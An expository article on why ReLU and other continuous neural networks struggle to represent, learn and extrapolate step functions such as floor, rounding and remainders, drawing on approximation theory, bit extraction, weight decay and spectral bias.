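# How neural networks learn and extrapolate functions with jumps, and why rounding is hard for them

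## Step functions, rounding and ReLU networks

A step function stays constant over stretches of its input and jumps between them, as rounding to the nearest whole number does. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training tunes until the network's outputs are close to those in a set of examples. Networks fit many smooth relationships well but have trouble with step functions for two reasons. The output of an ordinary network cannot jump, and the examples cover only a limited range of inputs, whereas a rule such as rounding applies to every number.

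Such rules appear wherever a continuous quantity is converted to a fixed set of levels. A thermometer that displays whole degrees rounds the temperature, and the converter inside any digital sensor rounds a voltage. Regulations and control software contain thresholds, such as an instruction to brake when the distance ahead falls below 20 metres. A robot's foot exerts no force on the ground until contact, when its velocity changes almost instantly. Written arithmetic also uses step functions. To add 27 and 15, one adds 7 and 5 to get 12, writes the remainder 2 and carries the 1, which is 12/10 rounded down.

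### Floor, round, fractional part and remainder

The floor of x, written floor(x), is the largest integer less than or equal to x. Under the convention that ties such as 2.5 round up, rounding to the nearest integer is round(x) = floor(x + 1/2). The fractional part is {x} = x − floor(x), which is at least 0 and less than 1. The remainder of x for a modulus p is x mod p = x − p·floor(x/p), the amount left after removing as many whole copies of p as fit. Programmers also use truncation, which drops the digits after the decimal point. It agrees with the floor for positive numbers but can differ for negative ones. For example, floor(−2.4) is −3, while truncating −2.4 gives −2.

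| x | floor(x) | round(x) | {x} | x mod 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 2 | 2 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| 2.99 | 2 | 3 | 0.99 | 2.99 |
| 3.0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The floor function rises from 2 to 3 when its input goes from 2.99 to 3, and it rises by the same amount when the input starts at 2.9999. This sudden change is a jump, and the stretch from 2 up to 3, where the floor stays at 2, is a plateau. The rounding function jumps halfway between whole numbers, so it already gives 3 at 2.99. The fractional part and the remainder have no plateaus. They climb with slope 1 and then drop to zero, so their graphs have a sawtooth shape. For a remainder, this drop is called the wraparound.

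In every row of the table, floor(x) + {x} = x. At each whole number, the floor jumps up by 1 and the fractional part drops by 1, so the jumps cancel in the sum. A network that computed either function exactly could therefore compute the other by subtracting the first from x, which networks can do without error.

All of these are rounding-type functions, which map a continuous range of inputs to discrete levels or return the remainder. The jumps are unavoidable because a continuous function on an interval takes every value between any two of its values. A function with only whole-number values must therefore either jump or stay constant.

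### ReLU networks as chains of straight pieces

The networks in most of the theory consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Such a unit multiplies its input x by a weight w, adds a constant b (the bias), and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. In symbols, it outputs ReLU(wx + b), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Its graph is flat on one side of the point x = −b/w and a sloping straight line on the other. The point where the slope changes is a breakpoint. A network with one input and a single layer of n units adds up the outputs of the units, each with its own weight, plus a constant:

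f(x) = c + a₁·ReLU(w₁x + b₁) + … + aₙ·ReLU(wₙx + bₙ)

For example, the function f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 2) is a sum of three units. Left of 0, every unit outputs zero. From 0 to 1, only ReLU(x) is active, and f rises with slope 1. At 1, the middle term adds −2 to the slope, so f falls with slope −1. At 2, the last term brings the slope back to 0. The graph is a tent with its peak at height 1.

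The same method builds any function made of connected straight pieces. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of hand-built network components, starts with the line of the leftmost piece and adds (mₖ − mₖ₋₁)·ReLU(x − xₖ) at each breakpoint xₖ, where mₖ₋₁ and mₖ are the slopes before and after it. Each added unit corrects the slope to the right of its breakpoint without changing the graph to the left. The proof in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units* (2016) uses a similar description, in which the coordinates of the breakpoints and the slopes of the two end pieces determine the whole function. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) connects these functions to the older subject of free-knot linear splines, whose breakpoints can move, as they do when a network is trained.

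Deeper networks feed the outputs of one layer of units into the next. This can greatly increase the number of pieces, but the number stays finite and the pieces stay joined. Petersen and Zech (2024) prove in *Mathematical theory of deep learning* that every ReLU network computes a continuous function made of finitely many linear pieces, and that any such function can be computed exactly by some ReLU network. *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* (2026), which studies how many layers this exact equality requires, distinguishes it sharply from approximation on a bounded region. No ReLU network can equal the floor function on the whole number line, because the floor function has jumps and infinitely many pieces, either of which is enough to rule it out.

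Many language models use smoother units, such as the Gaussian error linear unit (GELU), which curves where a ReLU has a corner. A network of GELUs is not piecewise linear, but it is still continuous, so it cannot jump.

### A ramp from two units

The nearest that a ReLU network comes to a jump is a short, steep piece between two flat ones. Two units are enough:

(ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − δ))/δ

Here δ is a small positive width. For x below 0, both units output zero, so the result is 0. Between 0 and δ, the first unit outputs x and the second outputs zero, so the result is x/δ. Above δ, the result is (x − (x − δ))/δ, which is exactly 1. With δ = 0.1, the input 0.04 gives 0.4 and the input 2 gives 1. The ramp has slope 1/δ, so halving its width means doubling the weights, and finite weights cannot reduce the width to zero.

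A network can imitate the floor function for inputs from 0 to 9.5 by adding ramps to form a staircase. It needs a ramp just before each whole number from 1 to 9, so that each ramp ends where the floor jumps. These nine ramps take eighteen units. With δ = 0.02, the staircase correctly gives 2 at x = 2.3 and 3 at x = 3.0. At x = 2.99, it is halfway up a ramp and gives 2.5, where the floor is 2. Subtracting the staircase from x imitates the fractional part but has the same fault, giving 0.49 instead of 0.99 at x = 2.99.

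Yang and colleagues list the two-unit ramp under comparisons such as "is x greater than zero?", which they class as approximate. They warn that inputs on the ramp are "to be avoided". They also point out that the step would become exact if values below the tolerance rounded down to zero. The rounding would then happen in the number format rather than in the network.

Their list of exact constructions includes every Boolean function, that is, every rule that turns a string of zeros and ones into a zero or a one. The outputs of such a rule are as separated as those of the floor function, but its inputs are separated too, so the sloping pieces can lie in the gaps between inputs. Remainders of whole numbers work the same way. For the inputs 0 to 5, the remainders modulo 3 are 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2, and a continuous zigzag passes through all six points. A jump prevents exact representation only when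 inputs can lie arbitrarily close to it.

### Training, and error inside and outside the training range

In practice, a network's weights are learned through training rather than set by hand. Training starts with random parameters and a set of examples, each pairing an input xᵢ with a target yᵢ. For the floor function, yᵢ = floor(xᵢ). The usual measure of fit for numerical outputs is the mean squared error, the average of (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² over the examples. Gradient descent lowers this error by repeatedly computing how it would change with each parameter, then moving every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces it.

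Suppose a model outputs a single constant c, currently 2.5, and its only target is 2. The squared error is 0.25, and its derivative with respect to c is 2(c − 2) = 1. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 moves c to 2.4, and further steps bring it closer to 2. A real network updates all its parameters together in this way, usually with a random batch of examples for each step.

Gradient descent uses the derivatives of the error with respect to the parameters, not the slope of the target, so it can still run when the target has jumps. But it may not find a good network. Petersen and Zech explain that the error is typically not a convex function of the parameters, so it can have more than one local minimum, and in general nothing guarantees that gradient descent reaches the lowest one. ReLU networks have a further weakness. If a unit outputs zero for every training input, small changes to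 its weights do not affect the error, so the derivatives with respect to those weights are zero and gradient descent does not change them.

The training range is the region the training inputs come from, such as 0 to 9.5. We can test the trained network on new inputs inside this range, such as 4.37, or outside it, such as 14.37. The standard theory of learning, as Petersen and Zech present it, covers inputs inside the range, because it assumes that new inputs follow the same distribution as the training inputs. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) define the extrapolation error as the expected loss on inputs outside the region that the training distribution covers.

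A small error inside the training range does not guarantee a small error outside it. The staircase network with nine ramps and one with nineteen, whose ramps end at 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 19, are identical from 0 to 9.5. They therefore have the same mean squared error on any training set from that range, however large. At 14.37 the nineteen-ramp network outputs 14, which is correct, and the nine-ramp network outputs 9. The result of training depends on which of the networks that fit equally well gradient descent tends to find, and Xu and colleagues show that trained ReLU networks soon become linear as inputs move outside the training data.

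### The universal approximation theorem

People often cite the universal approximation theorem as evidence that networks can learn practically anything. In the version that Petersen and Zech prove, for any continuous function f, any closed and bounded region K of inputs, and any tolerance ε > 0, there is a network with one hidden layer whose output differs from f by less than ε at every point of K. This holds for any activation function that is continuous and not a polynomial, including ReLU. The theorem guarantees only that such a network exists, and it doesn't limit the number of units or give a method for finding the weights.

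The theorem requires a continuous target and a bounded region, and rounding is not continuous. Suppose a continuous function stayed within 0.4 of floor(x) everywhere from 2 to 3. It would have to be at most 2.4 just below 3 and at least 2.6 at 3 itself. A continuous function cannot jump like that, so adding units to a ReLU network does not help. Petersen and Zech note, however, that networks can approximate discontinuous functions as closely as one likes under other measures of distance. Average error over all inputs is one such measure, because a network that replaces the jump with a narrow ramp is wrong on only a small share of inputs.

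Extrapolation violates the condition that inputs stay within a bounded region K, a detail that Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) call "often overlooked" in *Exactness at Inference*. They argue that additional layers add more pieces inside K, but no data constrain the fit outside it.

A target function can violate one condition and meet the other. The floor function on the interval from 0 to 9.5 has a bounded region but is not continuous. An endless zigzag without jumps is continuous, but its region, the entire number line, is unbounded. The floor function on the entire number line violates both conditions.

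### Representing, learning and extrapolating

Claims about networks and rounding tend to run together three questions that need different kinds of evidence:

- Can a network of the given kind represent the function, exactly or within some tolerance?
- Does training by gradient descent find such a network?
- What does the trained network output beyond its training range?

Gradient descent can miss a good approximation that a ReLU network is able to represent, even for a target as simple as x². Rocha and colleagues fitted x² between −3 and 3 with networks of twelve units, which can have at most twelve breakpoints. As the number of training points rose from 5 to 150, the number of breakpoints used rose only from 10 to 12, but the error fell from 0.399 to 0.052. Nearly all of the improvement came from better placement of the breakpoints. They also trained 24 networks of various widths and compared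 each with the best possible chain of line segments with the same number of pieces. Every trained network had a larger maximum error than that optimum, by a factor of between 1.3 and 14.9.

A ReLU network can exactly represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth if the teeth are continuous. But Rocha and colleagues argue that a network trained on three of the teeth will not produce the other forty-seven, because the training data contain no information about their corners. They contrast this with the absolute value |x|, which has a single corner at zero. When the training range includes that corner, a ReLU network recovers the function and extrapolates it with essentially no error.

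Extrapolation can therefore succeed when every breakpoint of the target lies inside the training range, because the outermost pieces the network has seen then continue beyond that range. A rule with a single threshold can nearly meet this condition, with a ramp in place of its jump. Rounding over the whole number line cannot, because any bounded training range leaves out infinitely many of its jumps.

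## What is proved about copying a jump with a continuous network

On a bounded range, a ReLU network can replace each jump with a ramp, so the error lies on the ramps. Mathematicians have worked out how large this error must be, how steep the ramps must be to make it small on average, and how many units it takes to build them.

### The half-jump bound

The argument that no continuous function stays within 0.4 of floor(x) near the jump at x = 3 works for every tolerance below 0.5. If g is continuous and g(3) is at most 2.5, g is wrong by at least 0.5 at x = 3. If g(3) is greater than 2.5, g is also above 2.5 at inputs slightly below 3, where the floor is 2, so it is wrong by more than 0.5 there.

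The proof uses only the continuity of g, so it covers ReLU and GELU networks of any size and with any weights, however they were trained. For a jump of height h, the same argument gives an error of at least h/2. A remainder drops by the whole modulus when it wraps around, so every continuous approximation of x mod 10 is off by at least 5 somewhere.

Because of this bound, the maximum error is a poor measure of how well a network imitates a step function. The straight line x − 1/2 has no plateaus, but it never differs from floor(x) by more than 0.5, because the difference is {x} − 1/2. No continuous network has a smaller maximum error on a range with a jump inside it. Petersen and Voigtlaender (2017), in *Optimal approximation of piecewise smooth functions using deep ReLU neural networks*, measure error by averages because approximation in the maximum norm is impossible for functions with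 jumps.

### Average error and the slope of the ramp

Suppose a ramp of width δ replaces a jump of height 1, with the jump at the ramp's centre. Moving from left to right, the error grows steadily from 0 to 1/2, changes sign at the jump, and shrinks back to 0. At a distance s from either end of the ramp, its size is s/δ. The squared error, integrated over the whole ramp, is

2 · ∫₀^(δ/2) (s/δ)² ds = δ/12.

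Since the slope is 1/δ, an integrated squared error of ε per jump corresponds to δ = 12ε and a slope of 1/(12ε).

No other shape achieves the same error with a gentler slope. Suppose a continuous function has slope at most K and is at height c above the lower plateau when it reaches the jump. To the left of the jump, it climbs from 0 to c over a distance of at least c/K, which adds at least c³/(3K) to the integrated squared error. To the right, it must climb the remaining 1 − c, which adds at least (1 − c)³/(3K). The sum is smallest when c = 1/2, where it equals 1/(12K).

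The staircase with nine ramps of width 0.02, on the range from 0 to 9.5, provides a numerical example. Its ramps ended at the jumps, so the error on each one rose to nearly 1 and the integrated squared error was δ/3 per ramp. In total this is 9 × 0.02/3 = 0.06, and dividing by the length of the range gives a mean squared error of about 0.0063. Moving every ramp 0.01 to the right centres it on its jump and cuts the mean squared error to a quarter, about 0.0016. The line x − 1/2 has a mean squared error of 1/12, or about 0.083. Narrower centred ramps give the following values:

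| Ramp width δ | Slope | Share of inputs on a ramp | Mean squared error | Maximum error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50 | 1.9% | 0.0016 | 0.5 |
| 0.002 | 500 | 0.19% | 0.00016 | 0.5 |
| 0.0002 | 5,000 | 0.019% | 0.000016 | 0.5 |

Each tenfold reduction in mean squared error requires a tenfold increase in slope, which also makes training harder. The number of units stays at eighteen. The error at an input exactly on a jump does not shrink, so someone who looks only at the mean squared error would miss it.

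### Counting pieces

A floor function with N plateaus has N − 1 jumps. A continuous network replaces each jump with a ramp, which has a breakpoint at each end, so the approximation has 2(N − 1) breakpoints, or about 2N. In a network with one hidden layer, each unit contributes at most one breakpoint, so the network needs about 2N units.

Adding layers multiplies the number of linear pieces. If one layer's output rises and falls several times across the input range, the next layer can repeat its own pieces on each rise and fall. Matus Telgarsky proved that a ReLU network with one input and ℓ layers of m units has at most (2m)^ℓ linear pieces.

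Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention*, use this count to prove a lower limit on the size of any network that rounds. Their lemma concerns a network that rounds numbers written with p′ binary digits, or bits, to numbers with p bits, where p′ is larger than p. If the network has ℓ layers of width m, then

(2m)^ℓ ≥ 2^p.

The proof shows that each of the 2^p possible outputs needs its own linear piece. Let x₁ and x₂ be the smallest inputs that round to two neighbouring outputs, y₁ and y₂. Since the inputs are finer than the outputs, another input x lies between x₁ and x₂ and also rounds to y₁. If x₁ and x₂ were on the same linear piece, the network's output at x would lie strictly between y₁ and y₂ instead of equalling y₁. So x₁ and x₂ must be on different pieces, and Telgarsky's count limits how many pieces the network can have.

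Rounding to 16 bits produces 2^16 = 65,536 different outputs. The lemma then gives these minimum sizes:

| Layers ℓ | Condition on the width m | Minimum width | Minimum number of units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2m ≥ 65,536 | 32,768 | 32,768 |
| 2 | 2m ≥ 256 | 128 | 256 |
| 4 | 2m ≥ 16 | 8 | 32 |

These numbers are lower limits, and a network that rounds may need to be larger. For one layer, the limit is too low. A single layer of m units has at most m + 1 pieces, so a one-layer network needs at least 65,535 units. The staircase with full plateaus uses 131,070.

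The lemma matters for transformers, the networks behind most language models. A transformer's attention computes weighted averages over all positions in a text, and small errors in these averages can build up from layer to layer. One proposed remedy is to round the values to a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the text. Since 2 raised to that number is a power of n, Yang and colleagues conclude that if the number of layers is fixed, the width of the rounding network must grow at least as fast as some power of n. A single fixed network therefore cannot do this rounding for texts of every length.

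Other constructions show how many plateaus a network of a given size can produce. *Optimal Approximation Rate of ReLU Networks in terms of Width and Depth* (Shen, Yang and Zhang, 2021) constructs a network with one input, width 8N + 3 and depth 2L + 5 for any positive whole numbers N and L. On the interval from 0 to 1, its output is a staircase with N²L²·floor(log₃(N + 2)) plateaus at the heights 0, 1, 2 and so on. The output matches the staircase exactly except in a gap before each jump, which can be made as narrow as desired. With N = 7 and L = 10, the network is 59 units wide and 25 layers deep, so it has at most 1,475 units. It produces 9,800 plateaus, for which a single layer would need 19,598 units.

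Shen and colleagues use these plateaus as an intermediate step in approximating continuous functions. A continuous function hardly changes across a sufficiently narrow gap, so they can correct the output in the gaps with a wider and slightly deeper network. This correction fails for the floor function, which changes by 1 across every gap, however narrow.

### Bit extraction

Bit extraction is a way for a deep network to read the binary digits of its input one at a time. For x between 0 and 1, it gives a compact way to compute floor(2^c·x), the whole number formed by the first c binary digits of x. For example, 0.6875 is 0.1011 in binary. Its first three digits, 101, form the number 5, and floor(8 × 0.6875) = floor(5.5) = 5.

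Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Width is Less Important than Depth in ReLU Neural Networks*, use bit extraction to show that narrow, deep networks can approximate wide ones. Their method packs many values into the digits of a single number and unpacks them when needed. One of their constructions computes floor(2^c·x) as follows:

1. Build a tent with the function φ(z) = ReLU(ReLU(2z) − ReLU(4z − 2)). It rises from 0 to 1 as z goes from 0 to 1/2, then falls back to 0 at z = 1.
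2. Apply φ repeatedly. Two applications give two tents side by side, and i applications give 2^(i−1) tents whose sides have slopes of 2^i and −2^i. The i-th binary digit of x is 0 where x lies under the rising side of a tent and 1 where it lies under the falling side.
3. Shift the input by a quarter of a tent's width, which is 1/2^(i+1). The digit is now 1 where the tent function is above 1/2 and 0 where it is below.
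4. Use two units to make a narrow ramp centred on the height 1/2, which turns heights below the ramp into 0 and heights above it into 1.
5. Multiply the digit by 2^(c−i), its place value, and add it to a running total. Then repeat the process for the next digit.

For x = 0.6875 and c = 3, the shifted input for the first digit is 0.4375, and φ maps it to 0.875. This is above 1/2, so the digit is 1 and adds 4 to the total. The shifted input for the second digit is 0.5625, and two applications of φ give 0.875 and then 0.25, so the digit is 0. The shifted input for the third digit is 0.625, and three applications give 0.75, 0.5 and 1, so the digit is 1 and adds 1, for a total of 5.

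This network is four units wide. Two units build the tents and the reading ramp, one carries x forward, and one carries the total. The depth grows in proportion to c² because the network rebuilds the tents from the beginning for every digit. The output is correct except on a fraction δ of the inputs. Each reading ramp gives the wrong digit on a fraction of inputs about equal to the ramp's width, so a width of δ/c keeps the combined fraction below δ. The weights are at most of order 2^c/δ.

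In a faster version, Vardi and colleagues carry two slightly shifted copies of the tent function from one digit to the next. If the copy further to the right is lower, the tent is falling there and the digit is 1. The network has five units per layer and about four layers per digit, so 16 digits take roughly 64 layers and 320 units, compared with 131,070 units in a single hidden layer.

Adding depth reduces the number of units a network needs, but not how steep its function must be. Any continuous network that equals floor(2^c·x) on all but a fraction δ of the interval must rise from 0 to 2^c − 1 within that fraction, because it is flat everywhere else. Its average slope there is at least (2^c − 1)/δ, which is more than 6.5 million for 16 binary digits (c = 16) and δ = 0.01. Vardi and colleagues show that the weights can stay below a small constant if extra layers repeatedly double the signal,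 but the network's overall slope remains the same.

Errors on the ramps can also be much larger than in a simple staircase. Just to the left of x = 1/2, the ramp for the leading digit has begun to climb, while the later digits are still correctly 1. In the four-unit network with 16 digits, the leading digit is worth 32,768. At one point near 1/2, the network adds a quarter of this value, making its output 8,192 too high. The mean squared error may therefore be large even if the network is wrong on only a small share of inputs. Making δ smaller reduces the mean squared error but requires steeper ramps.

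The method also needs accurate weights. Suppose the first tent has a height of 0.99 instead of 1. Each later tent has sides of slope 2 or −2, so it doubles any error in its input. After six more tents, the error of 0.01 has grown to 0.64, more than half the height of a tent, so the seventh digit is already unreliable.

Siegel (2024), in *Optimal Approximation Rates for Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, describes a related problem in approximating smooth functions. Bit extraction stores information about many cells of a regular grid in the digits of a few weights. This lets a network represent a function on N cells with about √N parameters, far fewer than classical methods need. But larger networks need ever more precise weights, so no fixed number of bits per weight is enough. Siegel describes achieving this reduction in parameters numerically as "inherently unstable".

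### Jumps along curves and surfaces

With one input, a jump occurs at a point. With two inputs it usually occurs along a curve, and with more inputs along a surface. Petersen and Voigtlaender give the example of a network that predicts whether a material will break, given the forces on it and its properties. A sharp boundary separates the inputs for which the material breaks from those for which it does not. The network must reproduce the shape of this boundary as well as the jump across it.

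Their main theorem concerns functions of d ≥ 2 inputs that are smooth except for jumps along smooth boundaries. The number β measures the smoothness of the boundary, and is roughly the number of derivatives it has. To reach a root-mean-square error of ε on a cube with sides of length 1, a ReLU network needs at most a constant times

ε^(−2(d−1)/β)

nonzero weights. The number of layers depends on d and β but not on ε.

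The exponent depends on how accurately the network must place the boundary. If the network puts the boundary in slightly the wrong place, its output is wrong by the full height of the jump on the strip between the true boundary and the network's. The squared error from this strip is proportional to its width w, so w must be about ε². The boundary is a smooth function of d − 1 variables, and approximating such a function to within w takes about w^(−(d−1)/β) weights. Substituting ε² for w gives about ε^(−2(d−1)/β) weights.

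With two inputs and β = 2, the exponent is −1, so halving the error doubles the number of weights. With ten inputs and the same β, halving the error multiplies the number of weights by 2^9 = 512. The theorem does not cover a single input, where two units can approximate a jump to any accuracy if their weights are made large enough.

Petersen and Voigtlaender also prove that this rate is nearly the best possible. A network's weights describe the function it computes, and the length of that description in bits is the number of weights times the number of bits per weight. Describing every possible boundary to the required accuracy takes a minimum number of bits, so if each weight uses a number of bits proportional to log(1/ε), some functions require at least ε^(−2(d−1)/β) weights, up to a constant and a logarithmic factor. This limit on bits per weight excludes the extremely precise weights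 that Siegel describes.

The lower limit also holds for many other activation functions, and when the last layer picks the largest of several outputs, an operation that can itself jump. For functions with several inputs, the main difficulty is therefore describing where the jump occurs, and using a unit that can jump does not remove that difficulty.

### Networks whose units depend on the target

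One theorem seems to avoid all these limits. In 1957, Andrey Kolmogorov proved that any continuous function of several variables on a cube can be written as sums and compositions of continuous functions of one variable. Robert Hecht-Nielsen pointed out in 1987 that this formula has the form of a three-layer network. In 2020, Vugar Ismailov extended the result to all functions, including discontinuous ones, so a network of this form can represent the floor function exactly.

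The theorem is consistent with the half-jump bound because the network has discontinuous units. In a ReLU network, every unit applies the same fixed function and only the weights depend on the target. In Ismailov's network, the activation function in the outer layer also depends on the target and contains its jumps. The theorem is of little practical use because it provides no way to find this activation function from examples. With one input, for instance, a single unit whose activation function is floor(x) represents the floor function perfectly, but building that unit requires already having the floor function.

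Petersen and Voigtlaender discuss another result of this kind, in which the activation function is fixed in advance. With a certain smooth, steadily increasing activation function, a network with two hidden layers of 3d and 6d + 3 units can approximate any continuous function of d inputs to any accuracy. A similar result follows for functions with jumps if one measures the average error. Since the number of units depends only on d, the weights must contain all the information about the target. The lower limit on the number of weights implies that the weights in such a network must be extremely complicated or extremely large.

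### Exact rounding on a finite grid

The half-jump bound does not apply when the inputs come from a finite set, because the ramps can lie in the gaps between inputs. Suppose a network rounds two-decimal prices from 0.00 to 9.99 down to whole units of currency. No price lies between 2.99 and 3.00, so the output can rise from 2 to 3 there without causing an error on any price. Nine such ramps, each with a slope of 100, are enough to round all 1,000 prices correctly. Only an input that is not a valid price, such as 2.995, gets a fractional output.

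The required slope is the height of the jump divided by the gap between neighbouring inputs, so finer grids need steeper ramps. Numbers in a computer also form a finite grid. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, the largest number below 1 is 1 − 2^−24. Rounding down correctly at every number in this format would require a ramp with a slope of about 16.8 million. Exact rounding is possible in principle, but only if the network's arithmetic introduces no error on the ramp.

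Bit extraction can also be exact on a grid. Vardi and colleagues construct a network seven units wide that removes a chosen number of final binary digits from any whole number up to a given length. Removing three digits, for example, is the same as dividing by 8 and rounding down. The network evaluates the tent function a quarter and a half of the way from the input to the next whole number. Both points lie on the same side of a tent, so the network extracts every digit correctly. The depth grows in proportion to the number's length, and the weights grow exponentially. The rounding lemma also covers inputs on a finite grid, so an exact network still needs many pieces.

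In some cases the gap between possible values is wide, and a gentle ramp is enough. Yang and colleagues study transformers in which each attention step should return either 0 or 1 but returns only an approximation. They keep the error below 4e^(−3), which is about 0.2, and then apply the function

2·ReLU(x − 1/4) − 2·ReLU(x − 3/4).

Two units can compute a function that is exactly 0 for inputs up to 1/4 and exactly 1 for inputs from 3/4 upwards, with a slope of only 2 in between. When the correct values are 0 and 1, this function completely removes errors of up to 1/4 before they reach the next layer. In other transformers, the correct values can be arbitrary averages, which do not belong to a fixed finite set. Yang and colleagues point out that no similar correction is available there, so they have to limit how much the error grows from layer to layer.

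### Existence and training

In all these constructions, the target is known in advance, including where it jumps, so the weights can be chosen to put ramps or tents in the right places. Training has to find such weights from examples alone.

Shen and colleagues point out that their theorem limits only the approximation error, the error that remains with the best possible weights. This limit does not depend on the data or the training algorithm, so it does not include any error that training adds.

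The smallest network that works in theory may also be hard to train. A staircase in one hidden layer uses many units, but each ramp is separate, so misplacing one causes errors only near its jump. In a bit-extraction network, every digit depends on the same tents, so a small error in one weight can make most of the digits wrong. Vardi and colleagues leave open whether standard training methods learn a narrow, deep network more easily than a wide, shallow one that approximates the same function.

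## What is proved about learning rounding by gradient descent

Training data locate a jump only to within the gap between two neighbouring inputs. If the examples of floor(x) include 2.9 and 3.0 but nothing between them, any ramp from 2 to 3 within that gap fits them perfectly. Theorems about training describe which ramp training tends to produce and how slowly gradient descent sharpens it. For some families of functions, they also show that the gradients contain almost no information about the target.

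### Small weights and wide ramps

Many training methods use weight decay, which adds to the error a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. This makes the penalty large for steep ramps. A unit a·ReLU(wx + b) changes the slope of the network's output by |aw| at its breakpoint. Multiplying w and b by any positive number and dividing a by the same number leaves the function unchanged. If the penalty on a unit is (a² + w²)/2, the smallest penalty this rescaling can reach is |aw|, when |a| = |w|. The smallest penalty for a function is therefore the sum of the absolute slope changes at its breakpoints.

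The slope of a ramp of height 1 and width δ changes by 1/δ at its foot and by 1/δ again at its top, so the total change in slope is 2/δ. This total is 20 for a width of 0.1 and 200 for a width of 0.01. The ramp between 2.9 and 3.0 with the smallest total change therefore spans the whole gap.

*Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D* (Hanin, 2021) describes all networks with one hidden layer that fit a set of points exactly with the smallest weight penalty. The penalty excludes the biases and a separate linear term. Suppose neighbouring points are joined with straight lines. If the slope increases at one point and decreases at the next, every network with the smallest penalty must follow the straight line between them. This happens at a jump. With several examples on each plateau, spaced 0.1 apart, the slope rises from 0 to 10 at x = 2.9 and falls back to 0 at x = 3.0. The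 network is exact between examples on the same plateau, but its output is a straight ramp across the entire gap from 2.9 to 3.0.

With only one training example per plateau, the learned function may have no plateaus. The inputs 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and so on have the targets 0, 1, 2 and so on. These points all lie on the line x − 1/2, so the simplest network that fits them computes that line.

More data reduce the blurring. Suppose the inputs are random, with an average of N per unit of length. The gap around a given jump has an average length of 2/N, twice the average for all gaps, because a long gap is more likely to contain the jump. The integrated squared error, averaged over the possible positions of the jump within the gap, is one sixth of the gap's length, or 1/(3N) per jump. This is about 0.0033 with 100 examples per unit of length and about 0.00033 with 1,000.

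A penalty of fixed strength λ keeps the ramps wide even with unlimited data. A centred ramp of width δ has an integrated squared error of δ/12, so training minimises δ/12 + 2λ/δ. The best width is √(24λ), which is about 0.05 for λ = 0.0001.

Hanin's theorem describes the networks with the smallest weight penalty but does not prove that gradient descent finds them. Hanin calls it "plausible but by no means obvious" that it will when the penalty is gradually reduced to zero. Hanin also cites other researchers' result that adding random noise to the targets during training favours the same functions, even without weight decay.

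Training also has to place breakpoints near the jumps, and a new network may have few there. Holmes (2023), in *Points of non-linearity of functions generated by random neural networks*, calculated where the breakpoints of a one-layer ReLU network lie when its parameters are random. If all weights and biases are drawn uniformly from the same interval centred on zero, half the breakpoints lie between −1 and 1. Further out, their density falls as 1/x². On average, one breakpoint in 360 lies between 9 and 10, so a network needs 720 units to average two there, which is enough for one ramp.

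Rescaling the inputs to lie between −1 and 1 helps in this case. It helps less if the total length of the weights is fixed and each bias can be as large as that total. A network with 10,000 units then has only about 80 breakpoints between −1 and 1. Holmes offers such results as a reason networks have trouble with a simple sawtooth. The results concern random networks rather than trained ones, and Holmes points out that training data can force more breakpoints.

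### Spectral bias and the Fourier series of the fractional part

A Fourier series writes a periodic function as a sum of sine waves, called harmonics. For the fractional part, it is

{x} = 1/2 − (1/π)·[sin(2πx) + sin(4πx)/2 + sin(6πx)/3 + …].

The k-th harmonic of {x} completes k cycles per unit of x and has amplitude 1/(πk). A model that always answers 1/2 has a mean squared error of 1/12, which is the variance of {x}. A sine wave of amplitude r has variance r²/2, so the k-th harmonic contributes 1/(2π²k²) to that variance. The first harmonic accounts for 6/π² of the total, or about 61%.

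| Harmonics included | Share of variance | Remaining mean squared error | Width of a ramp with the same error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.8% | 0.033 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 94.2% | 0.0048 | 0.058 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 0.00050 | 0.0061 |

Since floor(x) equals x − {x}, it is a straight line plus the harmonics of {x} with opposite signs. A few slow waves produce most of the staircase, and a long series of fast, weak waves sharpens its edges.

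Networks tend to learn low-frequency waves first, which is called spectral bias. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a ReLU network with six layers of 256 units on a sum of ten sine waves, with frequencies of 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50 cycles. The training set contained 200 equally spaced inputs between 0 and 1. The network learned the lower frequencies first when all the waves had the same amplitude, and even when the amplitude rose from 0.1 for the lowest frequency to 1 for the highest. In the fractional part, the lowest-frequency harmonic is also the strongest, which favours the same order.

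Rahaman and colleagues attribute the bias partly to the size of the weights. How strongly a ReLU network can express high frequencies is limited by its number of linear pieces and its steepest slope together. The steepest slope depends on the weights, which grow only gradually during training. In their measurements, the weights grew as the network fitted the higher-frequency waves.

The same limit appears when each jump of {x} is replaced with a centred ramp of width δ, which multiplies the amplitude of the k-th harmonic by sin(πkδ)/(πkδ). For δ = 0.02, the 25th harmonic keeps 64% of its correct amplitude and the 50th disappears. At still higher frequencies, the amplitudes of any fixed ReLU network with one input fall at least as fast as 1/k², while those of a jump fall only as 1/k.

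When Rahaman and colleagues shifted the parameters of a trained network in random directions, the high-frequency waves it had learned degraded much more than the low-frequency ones. To express a high-frequency wave, the parameters have to be finely tuned to one another.

*On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (Hong, Siegel and colleagues, 2022) shows that the bias depends on the type of unit. Its theory covers a single layer of n ReLUs with fixed, equally spaced breakpoints, where gradient descent adjusts only the output weights. The error splits into independent components that each shrink by their own constant factor at every step, with smooth components shrinking fastest and rapidly oscillating ones slowest. The ratio between the fastest and slowest rates grows as n⁴, so doubling n makes the slowest component take about sixteen times as many steps.

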